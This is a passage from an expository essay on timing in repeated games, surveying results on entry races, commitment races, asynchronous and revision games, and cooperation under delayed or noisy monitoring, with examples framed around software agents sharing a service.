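Nearly all players entered immediately in the game with rounds but waited for the best joint time when the clock froze. In the games between these extremes, players waited longer when the lag was a smaller fraction of the game. This pattern contradicts subgame perfection. In the 280-second game, two players who entered together at the median time would each get over 35 of the possible 36 points.

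When the lag is short, an ε-equilibrium permits waiting, but it also permits every entry time from 0 to 40 per cent, so it can't explain why entry times rose gradually.

### Doubt about the other player

Calford and Oprea attribute the pattern to strategic uncertainty, which means players don't know what strategy their partner will use. They consider a player who will respond as fast as possible if the partner enters first, and compare entering now with waiting for the best joint time. These are A's payoffs at second 12 of the 60-second continuous game, calculated from the game's formula with a half-second lag.

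| | B waits | B enters now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 36.0 | 31.6 |
| **A enters now** | 35.7 | 32.0 |

A loses about 0.35 points by entering if B is patient, and about 0.39 by waiting if B is about to enter. A should therefore wait only if B is at least slightly more likely than not to wait too. At the start of the game, A loses 12 points by entering against a patient partner, but only about 0.2 by waiting against an impatient one. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a small chance that B is patient (about 2 per cent here) is enough to make waiting worthwhile, even for a program that acts on every fraction of a point.

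The last column of the earlier table shows the time when this required chance passes one half, and players actually enter close to that time. In the 10-second game, a player who enters at once against a patient partner gets 43.5 points, more than the 36 from waiting together, so no belief about the partner can justify waiting.

A simple decision rule called minimax regret also predicts the medians well. A player's regret is the gap between their payoff and the most they could have got, given what the partner did. Under the rule, a player chooses the entry time that minimizes their largest possible regret. Entering early leads to regret if the partner would have waited until 40 per cent, and entering late does if the partner enters just before.

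Calford and Oprea chose this rule after seeing their main results, so two further versions of the game provide a stronger test. Both versions cut the rate that a firm earns while alone in the market from 4 to 1.4. In the game with rounds, subgame perfection predicts no change, but minimax regret predicts that entry will move from the start to 20 per cent. The median entry time moved to about 20 per cent. With the freezing clock, it stayed near 40 per cent, as minimax regret also predicts. They had designed both versions to test ε-equilibrium, so they did not choose the payoffs to suit minimax regret.

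After thirty games, players in the 60-second and 280-second continuous games were no closer to entering immediately. One likely reason is that the first player to enter never finds out how long the other would have waited. Players learn whether partners tend to enter very early, but they can't rule out a very patient partner, against whom they would regret entering early.

### Claims that no reply can undo

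Automated traders on blockchains, which are shared public records of transactions, already compete by sending orders they can't withdraw. A trader can often profit by placing an order right after another trade moves a price. On some blockchains, traders can see such trades only after a delay, so they send orders blindly to try to get one in just after the price moves. *Timing Games* (Mazorra, Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) models this with a prize worth 1 that appears at a random moment in an interval. Each order costs c, and the first order to arrive after the prize appears wins it.

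Waiting makes an order more likely to arrive after the prize has appeared, but it also gives a rival more time to take the prize first. Suppose two traders compete and an order costs half the prize (c = 1/2). In equilibrium, neither sends an order in the first half of the interval. After that, the probability that a trader has sent its order by time x is ln(x/c), which reaches 69 per cent at the end of the interval. Both traders make zero profit on average.

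Traders send more orders when each order is cheaper. In the symmetric equilibrium, the expected total number of orders is between 1/c − 1 and 1/c, where c is the cost of an order as a fraction of the prize, however many traders take part. If an order costs 1 per cent of the prize, the traders together send 99 to 100 orders on average and spend nearly the whole value of the prize competing for it. A lone trader would need only one order, at the end of the interval.

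In markets run by language models, the buyer's habits can create a first-mover advantage. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which AI assistants choose among proposals from businesses. Businesses that responded first had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Choices varied most when GPT-4.1 was picking a contractor, and even then it chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third only 13.3 per cent. A seller that takes longer to prepare a better offer may lose the sale to a faster one. Newer models may compare offers more carefully, and a buyer can remove the advantage of responding first by waiting until a deadline to read any proposals.

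A promise can also be an irreversible move. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such an agent gives way to any binding commitment it learns about before it chooses, so each agent wants to commit first. Suppose A and B are bargaining over 10 processors. If A binds itself to accept no fewer than 8, B can only take 2 or get nothing. If both bind themselves to 8, neither gets anything.

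With L = 8, F = 2 and M = 0, Fudenberg and Tirole's formula gives α = 3/4. The agents then deadlock 60 per cent of the time, and each gets 2 processors on average, no more than if it had given way at the start. The processors don't become more valuable over time, so the benefit the agents give up by hurrying is time to think. According to *The Commitment Races problem*, an agent must decide how long to reason about game theory and about other programs before it commits. Reasoning for longer may lead to a wiser commitment, but another agent may commit first.

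An operator could slow some of these races with a rule based on the freezing clock. The provider of the processor pool could hold every claim for a short period and treat any other claim made during that period as simultaneous. If the period is longer than the slowest agent's reaction lag, an agent that claims at hour 9 gets half of 96, or 48, because the other agent will claim too. That is less than the 50 it would get by waiting until hour 10, so waiting becomes an equilibrium.

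A holding period works there because the second agent wants to match the first. It would not stop the race to lease a line on day 2, since the second agent would rather wait until day 6 than match. It also would not help in the bargaining example, where matching a demand for 8 leaves both agents with nothing. If agents could also withdraw their demands during the period, they could escape a deadlock, but each might then hold out until the last moment, hoping the other would withdraw first.

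## What changes when moves do not coincide

A holding period makes claims sent at different times count as simultaneous. Conversely, if two agents that used to choose at the same moment start choosing at different times, each chooses while the other's action is fixed and visible, even if neither chooses more often than before.

### Leaving a bad convention

Suppose A and B exchange data and can each use an old format or a new one. Each earns 2 a second if both use the new format, 1 if both use the old one, and 0 if the formats differ. Game theorists call this a pure coordination game, because the players' interests coincide completely.

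If the agents choose at the same moments, both can keep the old format forever in equilibrium, however patient they are. A gains nothing by switching alone, and B cannot see the switch in time to join. Lagunoff and Matsui prove that this equilibrium disappears when patient players take turns. Their proof starts from the good outcome and then considers situations progressively further from it.

Suppose both agents already use the new format. Let V be the lowest average payoff that any equilibrium allows from this point, with later periods discounted by δ. The agent whose turn it is can keep the new format, which pays 2 now and leaves the next mover in the same position, worth at least V. So V ≥ (1 − δ)2 + δV, which gives V ≥ 2. Since 2 is also the maximum payoff, neither agent switches back. A threat to punish by returning to the old format fails because the punisher would lose as much as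 the other agent.

If only B uses the new format, A switches on its next turn and gets 2 from then on. If both use the old format, the agent whose turn it is can switch, getting 0 for one period and 2 afterwards, an average of 2δ. Keeping the old format forever gives it 1, so it switches if δ is above one half. It has no reason to wait for the other to go first, since both lose from the mismatch whoever causes it. For agents whose exchange lasts 60 seconds on average, δ is above one half if turns are less than about 42 seconds apart.

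The theorem covers any number of players and randomly timed moves, provided that no two players can move at once. The gap between moves can be tiny. *An "Anti-Folk Theorem" for a Class of Asynchronously Repeated Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 1995) describes a game in which both players move once per unit of time, almost together and in random order. Although it resembles a game in rounds, patient players still end up with the best outcome, because the second mover sees the first move before choosing. If news of a move takes longer to arrive than the gap between moves, the agents are in effect choosing simultaneously. When some opportunities to move are simultaneous, the range of equilibrium payoffs widens gradually as those opportunities become more common.

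### How far the result reaches

Very patient players can fail to cooperate even when their interests are nearly aligned. In another of Lagunoff and Matsui's examples, each player earns 100 a second at the good outcome and 10 at the bad one. If only one player leaves the good outcome, that player gets 50 and the other gets −200. Both players like the good outcome best, but in one equilibrium both abandon it at their first chance.

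Suppose each player gets chances to move at random, d seconds apart on average, and A expects B to leave at B's next chance. If A leaves now, it gets 50 until B follows, which is worth 40d more on average than dropping to 10 at once. If A stays, it gets 100 until either player's next chance, which comes after d/2 seconds on average, and so gains 45d over dropping to 10 at once. Half the time that chance is B's, and A then gets −200 for d seconds on average. The other half, A leaves first and gets 50 until B follows. Together, these two cases lower A's total by 85d on average, so staying leaves A 40d worse off than dropping to 10 at once. Moving more often doesn't make staying the better choice, because all these amounts shrink in proportion to d.

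Some games have one outcome that is best for everyone, but their other payoffs differ between players. In these games, very impatient players can therefore get stuck in any stable convention, and very patient players can usually sustain almost any outcome. For some payoffs, only the best outcome survives when players are moderately patient. For example, if the best outcome has a payoff of 10, the lowest payoff is 0 and no other payoff exceeds 3, Lagunoff and Matsui's conditions for this result hold for a discount factor δ between 0.3 and about 0.51.

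The result for very patient players comes from a 1995 theorem by the economist Prajit Dutta, which shows that the folk theorem still holds for alternating moves when the two players' payoffs can vary independently. *A Folk Theorem for Asynchronously Repeated Games* (Yoon, 2001) proves a version for asynchronous play in general, provided that there is a limit on how many periods can pass before everyone has had a chance to move and that no two players have equivalent payoffs.

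The prisoner's dilemma meets the condition on payoffs. Agents that share the service and choose in turn can therefore sustain cooperation or flood it for ever, just as they can when they choose simultaneously. Firms that set prices in turn also have partly opposed interests, whether people or algorithms choose the prices, so asynchrony alone does not determine what they will charge.

### Revising a plan before a deadline

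In all these games, payoffs build up as the players act. In *Revision Games* (Kamada and Kandori, 2020), players instead receive a single payoff at a deadline. They prepare their actions in advance and revise them when random opportunities arise. Traders on some stock exchanges do this before the market opens, when they can post orders, see others' orders and change their own. In the main model both players revise at the same random moments, so the new feature is that neither knows whether they will get another chance.

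An example adapted from *Cooperation in Revision Games and Some Applications* (Kamada and Kandori, 2019) shows how cooperation can survive a known deadline. At midnight, agents A and B will each hand over the files they have set aside for the other. Each file adds 1 to the recipient's payoff, and sending n files lowers the sender's payoff by n²/20. Each agent would do best individually by sending nothing, but their combined payoff is highest when each sends 10 files, which gives each 10 − 5 = 5. The agents get chances to change their numbers once a minute on average. If either departs from the agreed plan, both set their numbers to zero at every later chance.

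In the best equilibrium of this kind, both agents set aside 10 files until one minute remains. If a chance then arrives with t minutes left, they cut the number to 10t, which is 5 files with 30 seconds left and 2.5 with 15 seconds left.

At 30 seconds, A could set aside nothing instead of 5 files and save 1.25. A keeps that saving only if no other chance comes before midnight. The probability of that is 61 per cent, so cheating is worth 0.76 on average. If another chance does come, B stops cooperating, and A loses cooperation that is also worth 0.76 on average. At every moment, the plan sets the number of files as high as this balance allows.

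As midnight approaches, punishment becomes less likely, but the temptation to cheat shrinks even faster. The gain from cheating depends on the square of the number of files, so halving a small number cuts that gain to a quarter, while the value of cooperation falls only by about half. A little cooperation near midnight can therefore support slightly more just before it, and so on back to the full amount.

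Each agent gets 2/e, or 74 per cent, of the full cooperative payoff on average. In 37 per cent of games, no chance to revise arrives in the last minute and the agents exchange all 10 files. Kamada (2012), in *Essays in Revision Games*, shows that the frequency of chances does not affect this average as long as the game is long enough, whereas faster reactions do help in games with flow payoffs. If chances came ten times as often, the decline would take up only the last six seconds. In a similar model of two firms adjusting their output before a market opens, the firms make about 97 per cent of the highest joint profit, compared with 89 per cent if they compete.

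### Why two actions are too few

Now suppose A and B can only hold back or flood, and receive the usual payoffs of 10, 14, 4 and 0 once, at the deadline. However little time is left, A gains 4 by flooding while B holds back if B gets no chance to respond. If B does get a chance, A loses at most 6. When each agent gets one chance a minute on average, the probability that B can still respond falls below 40 per cent in about the last half-minute, so A's expected loss is smaller than its expected gain. Both agents therefore flood whenever they get a chance to move in that period. Since neither will reward cooperation then, the same reasoning applies to the moments just before it, and then to the whole game.

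Kamada proves that if each player has finitely many actions, one of which is strictly best whatever the others do, then only that action survives, whether the players revise together or separately.

Finely graded actions are necessary for cooperation in such games but don't guarantee it. If sending each file reduced the sender's payoff by a fixed 0.5, the temptation to cheat would shrink only as fast as the value of cooperation. Kamada and Kandori show that cooperation fails in that case. A fixed response time, however short, also rules out cooperation between exact maximisers, by the same backward induction as in games with flow payoffs.

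A very small amount of generosity can fix this. In one of Kamada's examples, time passes in steps, players can revise with probability p at each step, and each unit of help gives the recipient twice what the giver loses. If players lose nothing by giving the first ε units, the amount of help they can sustain grows by a factor of (1 + p)/(1 − p) for every step further from the deadline. With p at 10 per cent and ε at 0.01 units, players can sustain 10 units of help about 35 steps before the end. Software always has some response time, so cooperation between programs in such games depends on their being able to give small amounts like this without loss.

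The punishment can end before the deadline. In *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games*, Hao, Shi and colleagues (2021) construct equilibria in which players retaliate for a set fraction of the remaining time and then return to the cooperative plan. Temporary retaliation suits agents that sometimes make mistakes.

### Separate chances to revise

A deadline makes good coordination more likely when each player has its own random chances to revise. Kamada's thesis proves this in a chapter that Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues later published. If one outcome is better for both players than any other, and the game is long enough, the players almost always reach it.

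The theorem covers games in which coordination looks risky. Suppose the best outcome pays each player 2, a player who aims for it alone gets −10, and every other payoff is 1. Close to the deadline, players who have both prepared for the best outcome won't change, because they might not get a chance to change back. A player can therefore prepare its part early and expect the other to follow. With five minutes left and one chance to move per minute on average, the risk that the other player gets no chance is only 0.7 per cent. Preparing for the best outcome is then worth at least 1.92, compared with 1 for playing safe.

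In the game with payoffs of 100 and 10, by contrast, a mismatch lowers the players' payoffs for as long as it lasts, and there is no final moment to reason backwards from. In the game with a deadline, usually only one outcome is possible even if the two players prefer different conventions, and which one it is depends on the payoffs and on how often each player can revise.

Separate chances do not rule out the declining cooperation of the file exchange either. Kamada reports that it remains possible with finely graded actions.

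### Rules that worked in rounds

These results assume that players work out how others will reply. Many programs just follow a rule, and a rule can behave very differently when the programs using it take turns.

Two agents on the shared service, A and B, both use tit-for-tat, and A floods it once by mistake. If they choose simultaneously, they then alternate, with only one of them flooding in each round. If they take turns, B floods in reply, A responds by flooding again, and both keep flooding on every turn.

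Under win-stay, lose-shift, an agent keeps its action if the other is holding back and switches if the other is flooding. In simultaneous play, this rule corrects mistakes quickly. If A floods by mistake, both agents flood in the next round and then both hold back. When the agents take turns, B responds to the mistake by switching to flooding, A switches back to holding back, B keeps flooding because A is holding back, and A switches to flooding again. The moves settle into a pattern of two floods followed by one hold-back, which repeats indefinitely.

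The table adds two more forgiving rules. Under generous tit-for-tat, an agent ignores a flood with some probability. Under a randomised form of firm-but-fair, an agent holds back whenever the other does, answers a first flood with a flood, and holds back with some probability if both are already flooding. Both probabilities are one half here.

| Rule used by both agents | After one mistake, simultaneous moves | After one mistake, alternating moves |
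|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Agents flood alternately, 7 each | Both flood for good, 4 each |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperation resumes after one round of joint flooding | Endless cycle, 6 each |
| Firm but fair | Agents flood alternately, 7 each | Cooperation resumes after two more floods on average |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Cooperation resumes after one more flood on average | Cooperation resumes after one more flood on average |

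In *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022) studied alternating games mathematically and in simulated populations. Cooperation still evolved under a wide range of conditions. But when players made mistakes, it required different strategies than in simultaneous play, and none of these was evolutionarily stable, meaning that other strategies could eventually displace any of them.

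If B forgives too often, A gains by exploiting it. With these payoffs, an agent that holds back gives up 4 and provides the other with 10. If B ignores a flood with probability q, A saves 4 by flooding once but loses an average of 10(1 − q) because B may flood in return. A has no reason to flood as long as q is at most 0.6. In general, the limit on q is 1 − c/b, where c is the cost of holding back and b is the benefit to the other agent. The same limit follows from conditions in *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025). Firm but fair meets these conditions for any probability of holding back after both agents flood, provided that the benefit is at least twice the cost.

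Sun and colleagues then let the benefit of cooperation depend on past behaviour, as it would if flooding wore out the shared service. In their simulations, 50 players used rules based on the latest moves and tended to copy players who did better. Cooperation cost 1 and gave the other player either 1.5 or 2. Players who took turns cooperated 13 per cent of the time when the benefit was always 1.5 and 28 per cent when it was always 2. They cooperated 48 per cent of the time when the benefit changed between the two values in response to their behaviour, because defection then reduced future benefits.

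Taking turns still generally led to less cooperation than simultaneous moves in such a changing environment, except when the most recent move had the most influence on the environment's state. One reason Sun and colleagues give for the lower cooperation is that when players take turns, the damage from a defection can fall on the other player first, so the defector bears less of it. This explanation fits the model better than mistrust and hesitation, which they also cite, because their simulated players have no expectations about one another.

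### Populations that copy their neighbours

The clearest case of cooperation that depended on simultaneous updating comes from a spatial model Martin Nowak and Robert May published in 1992. Each square of a grid holds a player that either cooperates or defects with everyone. Each player plays a prisoner's dilemma with its eight neighbours and with itself, then copies the highest scorer in that group. Mutual cooperation scores 1, defecting against a cooperator scores T, and everything else scores 0. When all squares updated together, cooperators and defectors coexisted in constantly shifting patterns. When Huberman and Glance updated the squares one at a time in *Evolutionary games and computer simulations* (1993), the cooperators died out.

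A calculation with T = 1.9 suggests why. Along a straight border between the two groups, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and scores 6, including the game with itself. A defector has three cooperating neighbours and scores 5.7. The border defectors therefore copy the cooperators, and if they all do so at once, the border moves one row toward the defectors.

If only one defector switches to cooperating, it has three cooperating neighbours and scores 4. The defectors on either side of it each exploit four cooperators and score 7.6, while the cooperators behind it score 7, so it turns back into a defector at its next update. Defectors can advance one at a time, because a defector at a corner can exploit five cooperators and score 9.5, more than the 9 scored by a cooperator surrounded by cooperators.

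The trap depends on the payoffs. If T is below 1.75, the defectors beside a lone cooperator score less than 7, so the cooperator keeps cooperating and the defectors start to cooperate. Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that cooperators can survive asynchronous updating for some payoffs, so Huberman and Glance's result does not show that asynchrony always destroys cooperation on a grid.

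The collapse on the grid and the endless flooding under tit-for-tat follow from fixed rules, under which no player considers what the others will do next. Changing the rule can reverse the result. The results on coordination and revision come from equilibrium reasoning, which allows for any strategy a player might choose but requires players who can foresee one another's replies. An agent that plans ahead could end the flooding under tit-for-tat by holding back once, losing 4 answers a second for one turn and gaining 6 a second from then on. Staggering two agents' schedules could therefore help them settle on a better data format if they plan ahead, but make a single mistake more harmful if they both follow tit-for-tat.

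## When actions are seen late or unclearly

In most of the games so far, each agent learns exactly what the other has done. On a real service, agent A may see only its own requests and an occasional timeout. Agent B may have caused the timeout by flooding the service, or a server may have restarted. A shorter reaction lag makes cooperation easier to sustain when agents see each other's actions perfectly, but faster play can make it harder when they see only noisy signals, because each short interval provides little evidence and the agents end up punishing each other for random noise.

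### The cost of false alarms

Pearce and colleagues found this effect in a repeated partnership. In a version of their model without rounds, two agents can't see each other's requests, but both see every timeout. Timeouts arrive at random, at a rate of λ per second if both agents hold back and a higher rate μ if one floods. Both hold back until a timeout arrives. Then, based on a random number both can see, they either flood for good, with probability α, or carry on holding back.

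Let r be the chance per second that the game ends, and let v be the average payoff per second that each agent can expect. Losing cooperation costs an agent (v − P)/r, so each timeout costs K = α(v − P)/r on average. If A floods for a brief time dt, it gains (T − R)dt and raises the chance of a timeout by (μ − λ)dt. It has no reason to flood if

(μ − λ)K ≥ T − R.

Timeouts also happen when nobody floods, so the threat costs each agent λK per second even if both always hold back. That leaves v = R − λK. The agents do best with the smallest K that deters flooding, which is (T − R)/(μ − λ), and this gives

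v = R − λ(T − R)/(μ − λ).

Suppose T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. Timeouts come every ten seconds on average if both agents hold back (λ = 0.1) and every second if one floods (μ = 1). To deter flooding, each timeout must then reduce each agent's payoff by 2/0.9, or about 2.22, so each agent averages 3 − 0.22 = 2.78. No equilibrium in which the two agents always act alike gives them a higher average.

Since α can't exceed 1, the plan works only if r is at most 0.8, meaning the game lasts at least 1.25 seconds on average. If it lasts 60 seconds on average, the agents should stop cooperating after only about 2 per cent of timeouts. A stricter rule would end cooperation more often than deterrence requires.

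More patient agents do not recover the missing 0.22. They lose more when cooperation ends, so they can use a smaller α, but K stays the same. Better evidence does help, because the loss equals (T − R)/(μ/λ − 1), which falls as μ/λ rises. With these payoffs, the gain from cooperation exceeds the loss from false alarms only if flooding more than doubles the rate of timeouts.

### When the signal is good news

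Now suppose the agents see a signal of good conduct instead. The service sends "running smoothly" messages at random, on average once a second if both agents hold back and once every ten seconds if one floods. The agents can punish each other only when no message comes.

If the agents decide every hundredth of a second, 99.0 per cent of intervals pass without a message when both hold back, and 99.9 per cent when one floods. To deter flooding, each silent interval must lower an agent's payoff by about 2.2. Because almost every interval is silent even when both hold back, these penalties would total about 220 per second, while cooperation yields only 2 per second more than joint flooding. If the agents must keep their actions fixed for three seconds at a time, silence is much better evidence of flooding, because its probability is 5 per cent if both hold back and 74 per cent if one floods.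 Patient agents can then average a payoff of 2.86.

Fast agents can't get the same result by agreeing to judge each other only every three seconds. Once a message arrived, A would know it was safe for the rest of the period and would start flooding. Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, describe a further problem. Each player expects the other to respond to early bad news by behaving better, so each leaves part of that effort to the other and behaves worse from the start.

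If neither agent sees any messages until the three seconds are over, the first opportunity disappears because A never learns that it is safe to flood. Even a brief flood must then be unprofitable, which requires a harsher penalty for silence, and patient agents average 2.26. The loss of 0.74 shrinks in proportion as the delay gets longer, but agents must also be more patient. Pearce and colleagues conclude that when the interest rate is low, shorter periods and faster reports both reduce the scope for cooperation, whereas a lower interest rate always increases it.

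### Signals that fluctuate all the time

Some signals are sudden events, such as timeouts, while others fluctuate continuously, such as a server's load. *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2005) compares these two kinds of signal in a game between one long-lived player and a series of opponents who each play once. For example, a firm can supply good or poor quality, and each customer buys only if they expect good quality. The analysis is nearly the same as for two agents who always act alike, because players can't punish one side by rewarding the other in either case.

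The table gives the best outcome as the players observe the signal more and more often.

| Signal | Best outcome in the limit |
|---|---|
| Sudden events, more frequent after cheating | Some cooperation, if the events are informative enough |
| Sudden events, more frequent after good conduct | No cooperation |
| Continuous noise, more erratic under cheating | Close to full cooperation if the firm is patient |
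| Continuous noise, more erratic under good conduct | Some cooperation |
| Continuous noise, equally erratic either way | No cooperation |

The last case fails because averages are hard to estimate over short intervals. Suppose that over one second, flooding raises the total load by as much as the load typically varies by chance. Over a hundredth of a second, the extra load shrinks to a hundredth of its size but the random variation shrinks only to a tenth, so each reading is only a tenth as informative.

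Suppose the agents take a reading every Δ seconds and punish when it is more than z standard deviations above normal. Flooding shifts the reading by √Δ standard deviations, which raises the chance of punishment by about φ(z)√Δ, where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The gain from flooding for one interval is proportional to Δ, so deterring it requires this extra chance to be at least cΔ, where c depends on the payoffs and the agents' patience. φ(z) must therefore be at least about c√Δ. An agent that holds back still exceeds the cutoff with a probability of about φ(z)/z, which is at least about c√Δ/z. With 1/Δ readings a second, there are at least about c/(z√Δ) false alarms a second. As Δ shrinks, z rises much more slowly than √Δ falls, so the rate of false alarms increases without limit.

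If cheating also makes the signal more erratic, very large jumps remain strong evidence of cheating however short the interval, and players can reserve punishment for those jumps. Fudenberg and Levine call the equal-variance case a "knife-edge" because even a small effect of cheating on the variance can change the result.

### Why two firms cannot collude on a noisy price

Sannikov and Skrzypacz study two long-lived firms that sell identical goods. Each wants both to restrict output, but neither sees the other's output. They see only the market price, which depends on their total output and on continuous noise. As the firms become able to adjust output more quickly, the most they can earn in equilibrium falls to what they would earn without collusion. This happens even in a version where it is easy to tell from the price chart whether the firms are colluding.

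The firms could try to avoid price wars by shifting profits from one to the other. Suppose firm 1 serves the whole market while firm 2 stays out, and they later swap roles. If the price drops, suggesting that firm 2 has secretly been selling, firm 1 keeps the market for longer. But then firm 1 gains by overproducing to push the price down. Since the price doesn't show which firm caused the drop, shifting profits to one firm to deter the other from overproducing gives the first a reason to overproduce. Payments between the firms fail for the same reason.

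A cartel that made lysine, an amino acid, ran into this problem when it tried to police a target price, because its members couldn't establish who was overproducing. They then had their trade association collect each company's output figures every month, and any company that had sold too much had to buy from those that had sold too little. This let the cartel identify the offender and gather evidence over a longer period.

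Players can sometimes cooperate despite noise and continuous time. Bernard (2016), in *Continuous-Time Repeated Games with Imperfect Information*, proves a folk theorem for players who receive only noisy, continuous information, if the signals distinguish well enough between different players' deviations. Players can respond to continuous information only by transferring value from one to another, but they can respond to a sudden event by destroying value too, as in a price war. The firms in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model can't transfer or destroy value effectively.

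If very fast and very slow reactions both prevent collusion, collusion should work best at some speed in between. *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2012) tested this with 96 participants in Tilburg, who chose high or low output and saw a noisy price. They had to keep each choice for one, two or three periods, and the payoffs made collusion an equilibrium only with two. Overall cooperation rates were 25, 25 and 21 per cent respectively, with no significant differences. The one-period group cooperated most at first, but over the seven games cooperation declined in the one-period and three-period groups and held steady in the two-period group. By the last two games the two-period group cooperated most, as the theory predicts, though its lead over the one-period group was not statistically clear.

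### Waiting until everyone has the news

News can also be accurate but late. If it reaches two agents at different times, and neither knows when the other received it, an immediate response can be misread. Suppose a report shows a flood in round 1, and A sees the report in round 3 but B doesn't see it until round 8. If A starts punishing at once, B may mistake the punishment for a new offence.

*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) solves the problem of late observations by making players wait before they respond. For example, if rounds last a second and news of each round reaches both agents within nine rounds, the agents wait until those nine rounds have passed before responding to that news.

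1. The agents divide the game into ten threads. Rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on form one thread, rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on form another, and likewise for the rest.
2. In each round, they consider only what happened earlier in the same thread. In round 11 they respond to round 1 and ignore any news about rounds 2 to 10.
3. By then, both have received all the news they need, so each thread works like an ordinary repeated game without delays.
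4. Ten rounds pass between one move in a thread and the next, so the discount factor within a thread is δ¹⁰ instead of δ.

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, grim trigger needs a discount factor of at least 1/2. The agents can therefore cooperate in every thread if δ¹⁰ is at least 1/2, which holds if the game lasts at least about 14 seconds on average. The same construction works for any equilibrium payoff that sufficiently patient players could sustain without delays, even if the signals are noisy.

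The method depends on timestamps. An agent that learns only that B flooded at some point can't tell which thread the news belongs to.

Longer gaps between threads make late signals rarer, but can't eliminate them if delays have no upper limit or some signals never arrive. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that patient players can still cooperate in two such settings. In the first, two players receive almost perfect signals when signals arrive at all, and their strategies treat late or missing ones as rare errors. In the second, players receive noisy public signals and tell each other every round what they have seen. If their messages disagree, they switch to the equilibrium of the one-shot game. This requires messages to travel much faster than signals.

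Small differences in when players look can matter. *Repeated games with asynchronous monitoring of an imperfect signal* (Fudenberg and Olszewski, 2011) returns to the firm and its customers, but lets each player check a common signal at slightly different, private times. If the signal consists of sudden events such as complaints, frequent checking produces the same results as simultaneous checking, because everyone soon sees any complaint. If it is a continuously fluctuating score, the best payoff from trigger strategies can be lower than with simultaneous checking. Suppose customers should stop buying when the score falls below 50. A customer who reads 50.01 thinks the firm is almost as likely to have read a number below 50 as above it, so the two can't coordinate their responses.

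### Students prefer live information

Evdokimov and Rahman (2014), in *Cooperative Institutions*, tested delay and communication with 248 students at the University of Minnesota. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma in periods of 0.15 seconds, with T = 20, R = 15, P = 2 and S = 0 per period. Each period, the game ended with probability 1/700. During a game, players never saw each other's choices or their own earnings. They saw a line that moved up or down one step each period, rising with probability 3/4 if both cooperated and 1/2 otherwise.

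If players respond only to this public line, no equilibrium can give a pair more than 20 of a possible 30 combined points per period. Delaying the information could raise that total. In one condition, players saw the line's movements only after each block of 100 periods, or 15 seconds, so in principle they could review a whole block at once. If both cooperate, they should expect about 25 downward steps per block. If they respond to 37 or more by defecting permanently with a probability of about three quarters, neither player gains by cheating, and each averages about 14.7 points per period, for a combined total above 29.

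In earlier proofs, players punish only if every step in a block is downward. This rule is unworkable in practice because with blocks of just 20 periods, players would need to be so patient that an average game would last more than 1,000 years.

| Condition | What theory allows | Estimated effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Live line, no messages | At most 20 points per pair | 56% cooperation (baseline) |
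| Line delayed by up to 15 seconds | More than 29 points | Down 10 percentage points |
| Players exchange plans | Still at most 20 points if the line is live | Up 11 percentage points |
| Periods of 1 second instead of 0.15 | At most 20 points, with more time to react to each signal | Down 3 percentage points, not significant |

Delay therefore reduced cooperation, although it could have increased it. The result is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that a better equilibrium exists. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and players who wanted to use the delay had to settle on a suitable threshold. The effect of delay largely disappeared once Evdokimov and Rahman accounted for players' opening choices, so many pairs had failed to cooperate before any delayed news arrived. They suggest that delay makes it harder for players to learn what kind of partner they have.

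The communication result contradicts the theory more directly, since pairs who exchanged plans and saw a live line earned more than the supposed maximum. Players announced how often they would cooperate in the next block and how they would respond to the line. On average, they promised to cooperate 63 per cent of the time and did so 69 per cent of the time. The players may not have been in equilibrium, or they may have based their choices on their own past actions as well as on the line, which the theory's limit excludes. Each point was also worth twice as much money in these conditions, so the messages may not explain the whole increase.

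Slowing the game made little difference. People can't react within 0.15 seconds, so in the fast game they effectively judge several signals at once. This should help them cooperate, but Evdokimov and Rahman found no sign that it did.

### Late sanctions in a population

A late punishment is a weaker threat between two agents, and in a larger population it can also make the level of misconduct rise and fall. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models "radical" agents that gain from breaking an institution's rules until it punishes them. On the shared service, these would be agents that flood it until the operator throttles them.

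Let x be the share of agents that flood, a the gain from flooding and C the cost of being throttled. The operator throttles with probability p, which rises with the share of flooding agents it saw Δ earlier. The share then changes at the rate

x(t)(1 − x(t))[a − C p(x(t − Δ))].

Flooding is steady at the share x* where the expected penalty, C p(x*), equals the gain. If the operator acts on current figures, any small disturbance dies out. With old figures, flooding keeps growing after it has passed x*, and throttling continues after it has fallen back below. The steady state becomes unstable once the delay exceeds

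π/(2C x*(1 − x*) p′(x*)),

where p′(x*) measures how sharply the operator reacts to a change in flooding. In Itkin's example, with a = 2 and C = 7, the limit is 0.47 time units. Making the response half as sharp raises the limit to about 0.88. Beyond the limit, the share swings up and down without growing indefinitely.

Itkin then simulated 240 agents on a network for 500 steps, 50 times per condition. Fixed agents chose actions at random with unchanging probabilities. Reactive agents misbehaved whenever the delayed alarm was low. Learning agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's long-term value. The table shows how often the radical share passed 40 per cent at some point in the second half of a run.

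| Delay in steps | Fixed | Reactive | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

Itkin concludes that reacting to old signals causes the instability and that learning partly protects against it, because learning agents remember past punishments. The protection is limited, since only about 42 per cent of the learning populations were stable without any delay, compared with all of the reactive ones. The percentages also depend on the threshold for counting a population as unstable. If the radical share has to pass 50 per cent instead, the share of reactive populations that are unstable at a delay of 20 falls from 96 to 64 per cent. None of the agents could reason about the operator's delay or coordinate with one another, which language models might be able to do.

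### What logs, receipts and shared state could change

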